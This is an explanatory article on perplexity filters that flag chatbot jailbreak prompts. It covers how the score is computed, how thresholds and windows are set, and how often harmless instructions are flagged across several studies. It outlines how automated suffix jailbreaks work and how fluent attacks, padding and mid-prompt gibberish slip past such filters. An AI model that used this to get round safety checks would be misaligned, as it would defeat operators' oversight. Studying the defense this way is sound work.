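# Perplexity filters for chatbot prompts: how often they flag harmless instructions and what the false alarms cost

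## What a perplexity filter checks

A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how unlikely the text of a chatbot prompt is, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Operators use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get answers that the chatbot is trained to refuse for safety reasons. It is particularly suited to jailbreaks generated by a computer search, which often read as gibberish. Harmless prompts can also get high scores, and in an early test the filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

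On 27 July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a method for producing such strings automatically, as Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) tested perplexity as a defense in August, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) did so in September.

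### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Unusual strings tend to break into more tokens than common words do. For example, OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, three of which ("t", "ik" and "token") make up the invented word "tiktoken".

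At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A chatbot uses such probabilities to write its answer. A perplexity filter instead goes through an existing prompt token by token and looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

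Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a prompt x of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where the p term is the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so after the minus sign an improbable token adds a lot to the sum and a probable one adds little. Dividing by n gives the average per token, and the exponential undoes the logarithm.

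Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 and 0.69, which add up to 7.60 and average 1.90. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 6.7. Multiplying the four probabilities (0.0005), inverting the product (2,000) and taking the fourth root gives the same answer. Jurafsky and Martin define perplexity in this second way, as the inverse probability of a text, normalized by its length. Without the normalization, every long text would look suspicious, because each additional token multiplies the text's probability by another number below one.

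A perplexity of 6.7 means that the model's average uncertainty at each step was about the same as in a choice among six or seven equally likely tokens. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three words (red, blue and green). If a model gives each color a probability of one third, any text in the language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, because the model gave four of its five words a high probability.

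The toy example also shows that perplexity depends on both the text and the reference model, which is the language model that supplies the probabilities. In the same chapter, one and a half million words of the Wall Street Journal have a perplexity of 962 under a simple model that ignores context, 170 under one that uses the previous word, and 109 under one that uses the previous two words. Perplexity also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, so a threshold of, say, 1,000 means little unless we know the reference model.

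The reference model can be different from the chatbot that the filter protects. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, while Jain and colleagues computed the scores with the chat models under attack. For scale, Hugging Face's software guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that the large version of GPT-2 gives a standard collection of Wikipedia articles a perplexity of 16 to 19, depending on how much preceding text the model is given.

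Because the score is an average, the prompt's length matters a good deal. If the third token in the worked example were badly out of place, with a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.05, the perplexity would jump from 6.7 to 56. The same swap in a forty-token prompt that would otherwise score 6.7 would raise the perplexity only to about 8.3. A single typo can therefore multiply the score of a very short prompt but barely change that of a long one. Averaging can also hide a patch of nonsense inside a long, otherwise ordinary prompt, which is why Jain and colleagues also tested a windowed filter that scores short stretches of the prompt separately and flags the whole prompt if any stretch scores too high.

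Common software can't compute perplexity for a one-token prompt, because it scores each token from the ones before it and skips the first, which leaves nothing to average. Alon and Kamfonas got no valid number for several ordinary replies in real conversations, including "yes", "thanks" and "continue". Anyone who builds a filter has to decide how it handles such prompts.

### Why machine-made jailbreaks score high

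The attack of July 2023 adds an optimized suffix, a string found by an automatic search, to the end of a harmful request. In outline, the search starts from a meaningless placeholder (by default, a row of exclamation marks), tries out replacements for its tokens, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer, repeating this over hundreds of steps. The attack caused alarm because it transferred between models. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that suffixes developed on freely available models also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

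Nothing in that search rewards readable text. A token stays if it helps push the model toward compliance, whether or not it makes sense after the token before it. What comes out looks something like the tail of this invented and harmless line:

> Suggest a soup I can make with leeks }} Tuesday.-- lampOf ((verily== seven Kettle;)

A language model can predict each next token fairly well up to "leeks", but hardly at all after that. Each later token gets a tiny probability and adds a large term to the sum, which raises the perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 prompts with the published attack code and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000, and none fell below 200 once they had excluded prompts that still contained the starting exclamation marks. A Wikipedia article scores 16 to 19, and this large gap explains why such a crude measure looked promising.

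Earlier work also used perplexity to look for planted text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes ONION, a 2021 defense against attacks that plant a trigger word in a text to make a classifier misbehave. ONION deletes each token in turn, scores the remaining text with GPT-2 and treats a large change in perplexity as a sign of tampering. A perplexity filter for chatbots is simpler because it deletes nothing and only compares the perplexity of the whole prompt, or of each stretch of it, with a threshold.

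### Counting the errors

A filter makes a mistake when it flags a harmless prompt or lets an attack through. The table covers 1,000 invented prompts, 990 harmless and 10 attacks, and shows how many of each an imaginary filter flagged.

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Let through | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of protective checks for chatbots, uses this rate to measure how much a check burdens legitimate users. It counts a harmless prompt as a false positive whether the check blocks it or only flags it, although the two affect the user very differently.

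The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. Machine-learning researchers usually call it recall or the true positive rate.

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. It uses the "flagged" row of the table, while the other two rates each use a column. In this example, precision is 9 out of 108, or about 8 percent, so eleven of every twelve flagged prompts are harmless, even though the filter catches nine attacks in ten.

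The cause is the base rate, the share of incoming prompts that are attacks, which is 1 percent here. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts had been attacks, the same filter would have caught 90 of them and raised 90 false alarms, for a precision of 50 percent. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same effect in real detectors of prompt injection, an attack that tries to insert the attacker's instructions into a model's input. With the same threshold throughout, one trained classifier has a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack, 0.431 when it is one in a hundred and 0.070 when it is one in a thousand. A precision figure therefore applies only to traffic with the same share of attacks.

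Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter sorts correctly, hides the problem. The filter in the table gets 900 out of 1,000 right, while one that never flagged anything would get 990 right but catch no attacks. Google warns against accuracy for this reason in its machine-learning course when one class is rare. It also notes there that each of these rates applies at a single threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, so an operator needs both the false-positive rate and the detection rate at the same threshold.

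### Surprise and harm

Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities of a prompt's tokens and doesn't measure what the prompt asks for, so a request for something terrible can consist of very probable tokens. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain wording, so by construction all of those requests passed. A chatbot with safety training should already refuse such requests, and the filter is meant to catch text added to a request to undo that refusal. But added text in good English passes too. Handwritten jailbreaks, which are often stories or role-play, scored much like regular text when Alon and Kamfonas measured a set of 79.

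Ordinary prompts can also have high perplexity. In the same study, some prompts from public collections of questions, instructions and conversations scored ten times higher than the attacks. A filter that relies only on a perplexity threshold therefore cannot flag those attacks without also flagging those prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested a near-worst case of overlap between the perplexities of attacks and harmless prompts. They took 1,012 machine-made attacks, many from newer methods that search for readable suffixes, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more readable attacks. They then computed how often a randomly drawn attack had a higher perplexity than a randomly drawn harmless prompt. On all six chat models, the figure was within four percentage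 points of 50 percent, which is chance. Because they chose the harmless prompts to match, the result isn't an estimate of the overlap in real traffic, but it shows that perplexity can lose all its value as a signal when attacks read well and harmless prompts are unusual, both of which happen.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the documentation for its open-source guardrail toolkit, describes two perplexity checks. One measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt and flags the prompt if either is too high. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it picks out prompts that are long and unsurprising, as many hand-written jailbreaks are. Both checks can be useful even though one treats high perplexity as suspicious and the other low perplexity, which shows how loose the link between surprise and harm is. NVIDIA warns that both will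 produce significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text.

An operator has to decide whether to run a perplexity filter and what should happen when it flags a prompt. These decisions are hard to separate because the harm from a false alarm depends almost entirely on how the system responds to the flag. The system could refuse to answer, answer as usual and record the flag, or first send the prompt to a slower, more careful check. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping every flagged prompt would be untenable at the false-positive rate they measured, but that the filter could still be useful as a trigger for other defenses.

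## Choosing the score and the threshold

An operator setting up a perplexity filter has to choose a reference model, the part of the prompt to score, and a threshold. The threshold comes last because changing the model or the scored part changes every score, and therefore the share of harmless prompts that exceed any given threshold.

### The reference model

A prompt's perplexity depends on the reference model. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a paper on attacks, reports the perplexity that one message in ten exceeds under each of four chat models, using 5,000 English opening messages from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The figure is 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for the larger of two Llama 3 models, 378 for the smaller one and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. A threshold of 245 would therefore flag a tenth of these messages with Mistral as the reference model and a larger share with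 Qwen.

The simplest option is a small, fixed model such as GPT-2. It works with any chatbot, including one that runs on another company's servers, and its threshold stays valid when the operator replaces the chatbot. However, it has to be run separately on every prompt. NVIDIA uses the large version of GPT-2, which took an average of 115 milliseconds per test prompt on a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

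GPT-2 was also trained mostly on English text, so it assigns higher perplexity to other kinds of text than a newer model would. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports a sign of this in a related task, detecting machine-written text. The same perplexity-based detector had a false-positive rate 6.1 percentage points higher with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, which was trained on more varied text, and with GPT-2 it did worse on multilingual text in particular.

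Jain and colleagues computed perplexity with the protected chatbot itself. This can add almost no computation, because the chatbot already calculates the required probabilities as it reads the prompt. But the operator needs access to those probabilities, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that some commercial services return only the finished text. The threshold is also specific to one version of one chatbot. Even a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's message) can shift the scores, since each token's probability depends on all the text before it.

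Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural network with a table of word-pair counts (strictly, counts of token pairs). They took about a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, and chose parts that cover web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. Then they counted how often each token occurs and how often each token directly follows each other token. The probability of token b after token a is

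$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}$$

where C(a,b) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(a) the number of times a occurs. If "thank" occurred 1,000 times and "you" came next in 700 of them, the probability of "you" after "thank" would be 0.7. Boreiko and colleagues also added 1 to the count of every possible pair. Without that step, a single pair that never occurs in the trillion tokens would have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite.

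The counting is a large job, but it happens only once. After that, scoring eight tokens takes seven table lookups and a little arithmetic, with no graphics processor. The table is also easy to inspect. When a harmless prompt gets a high score, the operator can see which pair caused it, how often that pair occurs in the trillion tokens, and whether it comes mainly from a source such as code or Reddit. Nobody can trace the probabilities GPT-2 gives to tokens back to counts.

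The table takes only one preceding token into account, so a sentence that makes no sense as a whole can still score low if each of its pairs is common. Boreiko and colleagues tried sequences of up to six tokens, but these separated ordinary text from attacks less well than pairs did, because even a trillion tokens of text leave out many ordinary six-token sequences.

### The stretch of text

A long prompt can hide a patch of gibberish from a filter that scores the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats (the unit of the natural logarithms in the perplexity formula) and 20 gibberish tokens with an average of 9. The average over all 80 tokens is (60 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 80 = 4.5 nats, so the prompt's perplexity is e^4.5, or about 90. A window that covers only the gibberish has a perplexity of e^9, or about 8,100. With a threshold of 1,000, the windowed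 filter flags this prompt and the whole-prompt filter doesn't. If the prompt is padded to 300 ordinary tokens, its perplexity falls to about 29, not far above the 20 that the ordinary tokens would have on their own.

One reason windows raise the false-positive rate is that a short window has few ordinary tokens to balance an odd one. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. A windowed filter can flag even a long prompt because of one such typo.

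The second reason is that a long prompt contains many windows, each of which can trigger a false alarm. If each harmless window has a 0.5 percent chance of scoring too high, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one window in a prompt of 20 does so is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5 percent. For a prompt of 5 windows it is 2.5 percent, and for one of 100 windows, such as a pasted report, it is 39 percent. To keep the 20-window prompt at 0.5 percent overall, the operator would have to bring the rate per window down to about 0.025 percent.

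Windows from the same prompt aren't independent. A prompt with one odd stretch, such as a block of code, is likely to have several, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer prompts and the filter flags a smaller share of prompts than the formula predicts. Boreiko and colleagues used a window of eight tokens that moves forward one token at a time, and set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of windows of ordinary text from the Dolma dataset exceeded it. They then tested the filter on 27,630 whole prompts from a cleaned-up version of Alpaca, a public set of instructions. These prompts average about 30 tokens, or 23 windows, so the formula predicts that the filter would flag about 2.3 percent of them, but it flagged about 0.1 percent. Part of the gap may come from overlap, since neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens. Alpaca's tidy instructions are also probably easier to predict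 than Dolma's mix of code, papers and Reddit posts, and the test left out prompts of fewer than 16 tokens.

Their threshold was a perplexity of 38,276, far higher than the figures for GPT-2. It's high partly because a table with one token of context assigns low probability to most text, and partly because it marks the top 0.1 percent of very short stretches. A threshold this high also makes one typo unlikely to set off the filter. Suppose ordinary pairs have a surprise of 5 nats and pairs missing from the table have 17. The threshold corresponds to an average of 10.55 nats over the seven pairs in a window, so it takes at least four unseen pairs to cross it, and a mistyped word usually affects only two or three.

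An operator who switches from scoring whole prompts to scoring windows needs a higher threshold. If the windows divide up the prompt without overlapping, the prompt's average surprise is a weighted average of theirs, so the highest-scoring window scores at least as high as the whole prompt. At the old threshold, the windowed filter would flag every prompt that the whole-prompt filter flags, and others too.

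Studies have found different best window lengths. Jain and colleagues found that 10 tokens worked best on average against attack strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six chat models. The best length was 1 token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for one. Windows of 20 tokens did worst on nearly all the models because they often included ordinary text along with part of the attack. However, Google researchers got the best trade-off with 20 tokens in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested defenses against instructions hidden in emails that the model reads. The best length seems to depend on the attacks, the surrounding text and the reference model, so operators have to test it on their own systems.

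Scoring only part of a prompt gives some of the benefit of windows with fewer chances for error. NVIDIA's check scores only the beginning and end of a prompt, and skips prompts of 20 words or fewer. Only those two stretches can cause a false alarm, however long the prompt is, but gibberish in the middle gets through. The Google researchers scored only the email, since an attacker could control that part. The user's own request therefore couldn't dilute the attack's score or cause a false alarm.

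Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the window with a running total. Their method measures how uncertain the chatbot is before each token, subtracts a typical value calculated from the system prompt, and adds the difference to a total that can't fall below zero. Ordinary text lowers the total again after a single odd word, but a long run of odd text pushes it over the threshold. On one model, with a test set that was half attacks, about 20 percent of the prompts the method flagged were harmless, compared with 34 to 45 percent for the windowed filters. The method lost its advantage in overall score, though, when they set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested it on that family.

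### The rule for the threshold

After scoring the prompts, the operator needs a threshold above which to flag them. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest score among AdvBench's harmful requests or, for the windowed filter, the highest score of any window in them. This rule sensibly aims to flag a prompt only if it looks stranger than any harmful request does without a jailbreak attached, and it needs no examples of real traffic.

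Setting the threshold at the highest perplexity found among the AdvBench requests guarantees only that those requests pass. Harmless users write things that AdvBench doesn't contain, such as code, lists of names and half-finished sentences, and the rule doesn't limit how many of these score above the threshold. Because the threshold depends on a single request, one with strange wording can raise it a great deal, and adding requests to the set can't lower it.

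NVIDIA used attacks to set its thresholds instead. The default threshold for its check on the beginning and end of a prompt is 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts with optimized strings attached, so the check catches 49 of the 50. Its false-positive rate on NVIDIA's set of harmless prompts was 0.04 percent. NVIDIA's other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity. Its threshold is the average value for a set of jailbreaks, and its false-positive rate was 7.44 percent. NVIDIA could determine both false-positive rates only by measuring them after it had set the thresholds.

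To fix the false-positive rate in advance, an operator has to collect harmless prompts, score them exactly as the filter will, and set the threshold at the score that only a chosen share of them exceeds. The 99.9th percentile gives a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on that collection, and the 90th percentile gives 10 percent. The Google researchers chose 1 percent on a set of harmless emails and described even that as high.

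If the operator of a windowed filter sets the threshold at a percentile of scores from separate harmless windows, this fixes the false alarm rate per window, and the rate per prompt then depends on how long prompts are. To fix the rate per prompt, which is what users experience, the operator can instead take the percentile over the highest window score in each harmless prompt. That rate is still an average over short and long prompts, so the long ones will have more than their share of false alarms.

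Estimating a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of text. Out of 5,000 harmless prompts, only five lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a threshold set there depends heavily on chance, and its true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.2 percent. Boreiko and colleagues used ten million windows, which leaves 10,000 above that percentile.

The percentile fixes the false-positive rate only for prompts like those in the collection, so adding more text of the wrong kind doesn't help. The Google researchers warn that no single threshold may suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to flag 1 percent of English prose, but 5 percent of the real traffic is code, and the filter flags 30 percent of that code. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or about 2.5 percent,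 and about three-fifths of the false alarms fall on people who sent code. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also recommend recalibrating periodically because traffic changes over time.

Another common rule uses harmless prompts and attacks together and picks the threshold with the best combined score. The usual choice is an F-score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the detection rate):

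$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

Here TP is the number of attacks the filter flags, FN the number it misses and FP the number of harmless prompts it flags. Setting β = 1 gives F1, where a missed attack and a false alarm count equally in the denominator. Setting β = 2 gives F2, where a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm. F2 suits an operator who would rather accept extra false alarms than miss an attack.

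The best-scoring threshold depends on the share of attacks in the test set as well as on the weighting of each kind of error. The table compares two hypothetical thresholds for the same filter.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| F2 if half the prompts are attacks | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| F2 if one prompt in 100 is an attack | 0.33 | 0.76 |

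On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the lower threshold gets a better F2 score, but an operator who uses it flags a tenth of harmless traffic. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the higher threshold scores much better. Research test sets often have a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, so a threshold that maximizes F2 on one of them will usually be too low for a real chatbot.

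Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 fails completely when the score carries no information about whether a prompt is an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose their thresholds this way on their perplexity-matched test set, half of which was attacks. The whole-prompt filter reached an F1 of 0.67 on all six models. A filter that flagged every prompt would get the same F1, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5. An F1 of 0.67 is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of 100 percent.

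Once the false-positive rate is fixed, examples of attacks can help an operator choose between filters. Boreiko and colleagues required that 99.9 percent of ordinary windows pass, then compared several scores and window lengths by how many of 95 optimized suffixes each missed. Windows of 8 and 16 tokens both missed none, and the team chose 8. An operator can compare reference models in the same way, by setting each model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and seeing which catches the most attacks.

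## Measuring how often ordinary instructions are flagged

### The 2023 test behind "one in ten"

The figure of one in ten comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran their two filters on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions for comparing the quality of chatbots' answers. They tested five chat models from 2023, each with six or seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They computed perplexity with the protected model itself and set each threshold at the highest score among AdvBench's harmful requests.

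Jain and colleagues published the share of instructions that passed each filter. Subtracting from 100 gives the share that each filter flagged:

| Chat model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

"One in ten" rounds up both averages, which were about one instruction in eleven for the windowed filter and one in sixteen for the plain filter. In the November 2023 revision of their paper, Alon and Kamfonas cite the same test as showing an average of roughly 7 percent. They don't explain this number, and neither average rounds to it. They probably mean the plain filter's 6.29 percent, since their paper is about plain perplexity filtering. The average of both filters would be 7.6 percent.

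On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the windowed filter flagged fewer instructions than the plain one because it had its own, higher threshold, which more than offset its extra sensitivity. With a shared threshold, it could not have flagged fewer.

The differences between models are too large to be due to chance. With Vicuna, the filter flagged 89 of 805 instructions, or 11.06 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 9.1 to 13.4 percent). With Falcon, it flagged 22, or 2.73 percent (about 1.8 to 4.1 percent). Part of the gap may come from how the two models assign probabilities to ordinary text, and part from the threshold, because a single AdvBench request sets each model's threshold.

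The choice of test set also matters a great deal. AdvBench has about 500 requests. If AlpacaEval's instructions had the same spread of perplexities, an instruction added to those requests would be as likely as any of them to have the highest perplexity, so its chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 1 in 500, or 0.2 percent. The plain filter flagged about thirty times as many, so most of the false alarms arose because ordinary instructions vary much more in perplexity than AdvBench's requests do.

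A higher threshold might have reduced false alarms without missing many more attacks, because the plain filter missed none of the optimized suffixes on four of the models and 1 percent on ChatGLM. The published table has only one threshold per model, so it doesn't show how quickly false alarms would have fallen. The result is best read as a measurement of five 2023 models with one strict rule.

### NVIDIA's two checks

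Two perplexity checks can flag harmless prompts at very different rates, even with the same reference model and test set. In NVIDIA's current documentation for NeMo Guardrails, its open-source toolkit, one check flags 7.44 percent of the harmless prompts, almost 200 times the other's 0.04 percent.

The check with the 7.44 percent rate looks for long, fluent prompts, the reverse of the usual filter. It flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity is above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,700 and a perplexity of 30 scores 90, so the check flags it. Gibberish of the same length with a perplexity of 3,000 scores 0.9 and passes.

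The filter doesn't distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts very well. At the default threshold it detects 31.19 percent of jailbreaks, and it is only about four times as likely to flag a jailbreak as a harmless prompt. Nothing in the documentation suggests that a different threshold would help much. Lowering it to 47.32, the median jailbreak score, would catch half of the jailbreaks but flag between 7.44 and 25 percent of harmless prompts. (A quarter of harmless prompts score above 18.78.) Raising the threshold can't eliminate false alarms without missing every jailbreak, because the highest-scoring prompt, at 3,418.62, is harmless.

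NVIDIA took the harmless prompts in this test from the same collections as the jailbreaks (AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat) and added 1,000 from Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions, so they aren't a sample of ordinary traffic. NVIDIA checked the false positives by hand and found some mislabeled examples, so the true false positive rate on this set is probably somewhat below 7.44 percent. It also found many prompts that read like system prompts. A chatbot whose users paste in long sets of standing instructions could therefore have a higher rate, but NVIDIA expects the check to be generally safe for simple question answering.

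The check with the 0.04 percent rate, which scores the beginning and end of a prompt, is closer to the usual filter. It detected 49 of 50 attacks, but that result was certain because NVIDIA had set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks. We would expect the check to detect about 96 percent of new attacks made in the same way, since about 2 in 51 would fall below the threshold. With only 50 examples, the true rate could easily be nearer 90 percent.

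The false-positive rate doesn't have this problem, because the harmless prompts played no part in setting the threshold, but it has two others. A rate of 0.04 percent is one prompt in 2,500, so unless the test set was very large, the figure depends on a handful of flagged prompts. The check also skips prompts of 20 words or fewer, so they can't cause false alarms. If many of the test prompts were that short, the rate among the prompts the check scored would be higher.

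Even so, 0.04 percent is far below the 6.29 percent of Jain and colleagues' plain filter, though both filters were aimed at the same kind of attack. They differ in the reference model, the part of the prompt they score, how they treat short prompts, the threshold and the test set. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. But the comparison shows that not all perplexity filters flag one in ten ordinary instructions.

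### Later measurements

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare newer methods with a simple baseline, a perplexity filter, but many of them provide little information about false alarms. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, compared a GPT-2 filter with other detectors by accuracy and F1, and neither number alone is enough to calculate the false-positive rate. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, scored 100 jailbreak prompts with a windowed filter at five thresholds but didn't run it on harmless prompts.

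Other papers set the false-positive rate rather than measure it. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* places each model's threshold at the 90th percentile of 5,000 real opening messages, so the filter flags 10 percent of them. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies attacks on the confidence that models express in their answers, uses the lowest threshold that flags none of the unattacked prompts, so the rate on those prompts is zero. The rate would probably be higher on new prompts of the same kind. If the threshold is the highest score among n harmless prompts, the chance that the next one exceeds it is 1 in n + 1, by the same ranking argument as for AdvBench.

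*SoK*, the comparison of protective checks, comes closest to repeating the 2023 test. Its perplexity filter uses Llama-2-7B as the reference model and sets its threshold at the highest perplexity in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless test prompts are the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. *SoK* shows the false-positive rates only in a chart, but the perplexity filter has the best false-positive score of 13 checks on OR-Bench.

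The perplexity filter's advantage on OR-Bench is real but narrow. OR-Bench consists of prompts that are difficult for content-based checks and fairly easy for a perplexity filter. A question about how to kill a process on a computer may trigger a check for dangerous content, but it is ordinary English, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag it. A test set of code and half-finished sentences could well reverse the ranking.

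In a stress test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used Llama-2-7B as the reference model and compared 724 attacks with three batches of nearly 800 harmless prompts, drawn from a multilingual set of questions and a set of instructions. They chose the first batch to have about the same perplexities as the readable attacks, and aimed for twice those perplexities in the second and three times in the third. A filter using 15-token windows flagged 37 percent of the first batch, 49 percent of the second and 99 percent of the third.

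The 99 percent rate partly reflects how Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold. They chose a new one for each batch to maximize F1. When a score separates attacks from harmless prompts poorly, that rule can favor a threshold that flags almost everything, as it did here. An operator with a fixed threshold would have seen a different rate, and few operators receive prompts this unusual. Even though the harmless prompts had high perplexity, the running-total detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose flagged only 29, 20 and 18 percent of them in the three batches.

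A trained classifier did much better on similar prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separately tested two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognizing unsafe content, with 16,573 harmless prompts, also selected for perplexities about three times those of the attacks. The precision and recall they measured imply false-positive rates of about 1.1 and 0.7 percent.

Newer classifiers have lower flagging rates on more ordinary material. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that several guardrails that judge whether a query has harmful intent flagged between 0.08 and 0.28 percent of queries when monitoring the same large chat model, averaged over five public datasets. Three of those datasets consist of mathematics or code, which NVIDIA's documentation and other sources describe as difficult for perplexity filters. The report calls the flagging rates "apparent" because nobody had checked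 every query, and some of those flagged may have been unsafe.

The table collects the rates for perplexity filters. The two marked "by design" follow from the choice of threshold and aren't findings.

| Test | Reference model | Threshold | Harmless prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, plain filter | Five chat models of 2023 | Highest AdvBench request | 805 from AlpacaEval | 6.3% (2.7–11.1% by model) |
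| Jain and colleagues, windowed filter | The same five | Highest ten-token window in AdvBench | 805 from AlpacaEval | 8.9% (2.5–16.2% by model) |
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | GPT-2 large | Average score of a set of jailbreaks | Non-jailbreaks from AdvBench, ToxicChat, JailbreakChat and Dolly | 7.44% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end of prompt | GPT-2 large | Second-lowest of 50 attacks | The same set | 0.04% |
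| Boreiko and colleagues | Table of word-pair counts | 99.9th percentile of ordinary windows | 27,630 from a cleaned Alpaca set | About 0.1% |
| *SoK* | Llama-2-7B | Highest in JailbreakBench | 805 from AlpacaEval, 1,000 from OR-Bench | Charted only; best of 13 checks on OR-Bench |
| *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* | Llama-3-8B | Lowest that flags no original prompt | The same original prompts | 0% by design |
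| *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* | Four chat models | 90th percentile of harmless prompts | The same 5,000 real opening messages | 10% by design |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 15-token windows | Llama-2-7B | Highest F1 | Three batches of 765–790, chosen for high perplexity | 37%, 49% and 99% |

The rates run from zero to 99 percent, and they don't fall steadily with time or with newer reference models. The lowest measured rates, from Boreiko and colleagues and from NVIDIA's check on the beginning and end of a prompt, come from very high thresholds. The highest come from prompts that researchers picked for being surprising. None of the rates was measured on a random sample of a working chatbot's traffic. The table's only test set of real users' messages is also the only one whose rate was fixed in advance rather than measured.

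*PIDS-Bench* gives a similar warning about its own figures for prompt-injection detectors. Of its 1,472 harmless prompts, 872 were chosen from public collections because they mention security, system prompts or related topics, and its creators wrote the other 600 as worst cases. An operator can't use a detector's false-positive rate on either group to predict the rate in a real application without knowing how common such language is there. Operators of perplexity filters likewise need to know how common unusual text is in their application.

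### Measuring the rate on real traffic

An operator who wants to know the filter's false-positive rate on a particular chatbot has to measure it on that chatbot's prompts. The simplest way is to let the filter score live prompts without acting on the scores, then check which prompts in a random sample it would have flagged. The sample should come from all prompts, including very short ones, follow-up messages and pasted documents, because public test sets tend to consist of complete, well-formed instructions.

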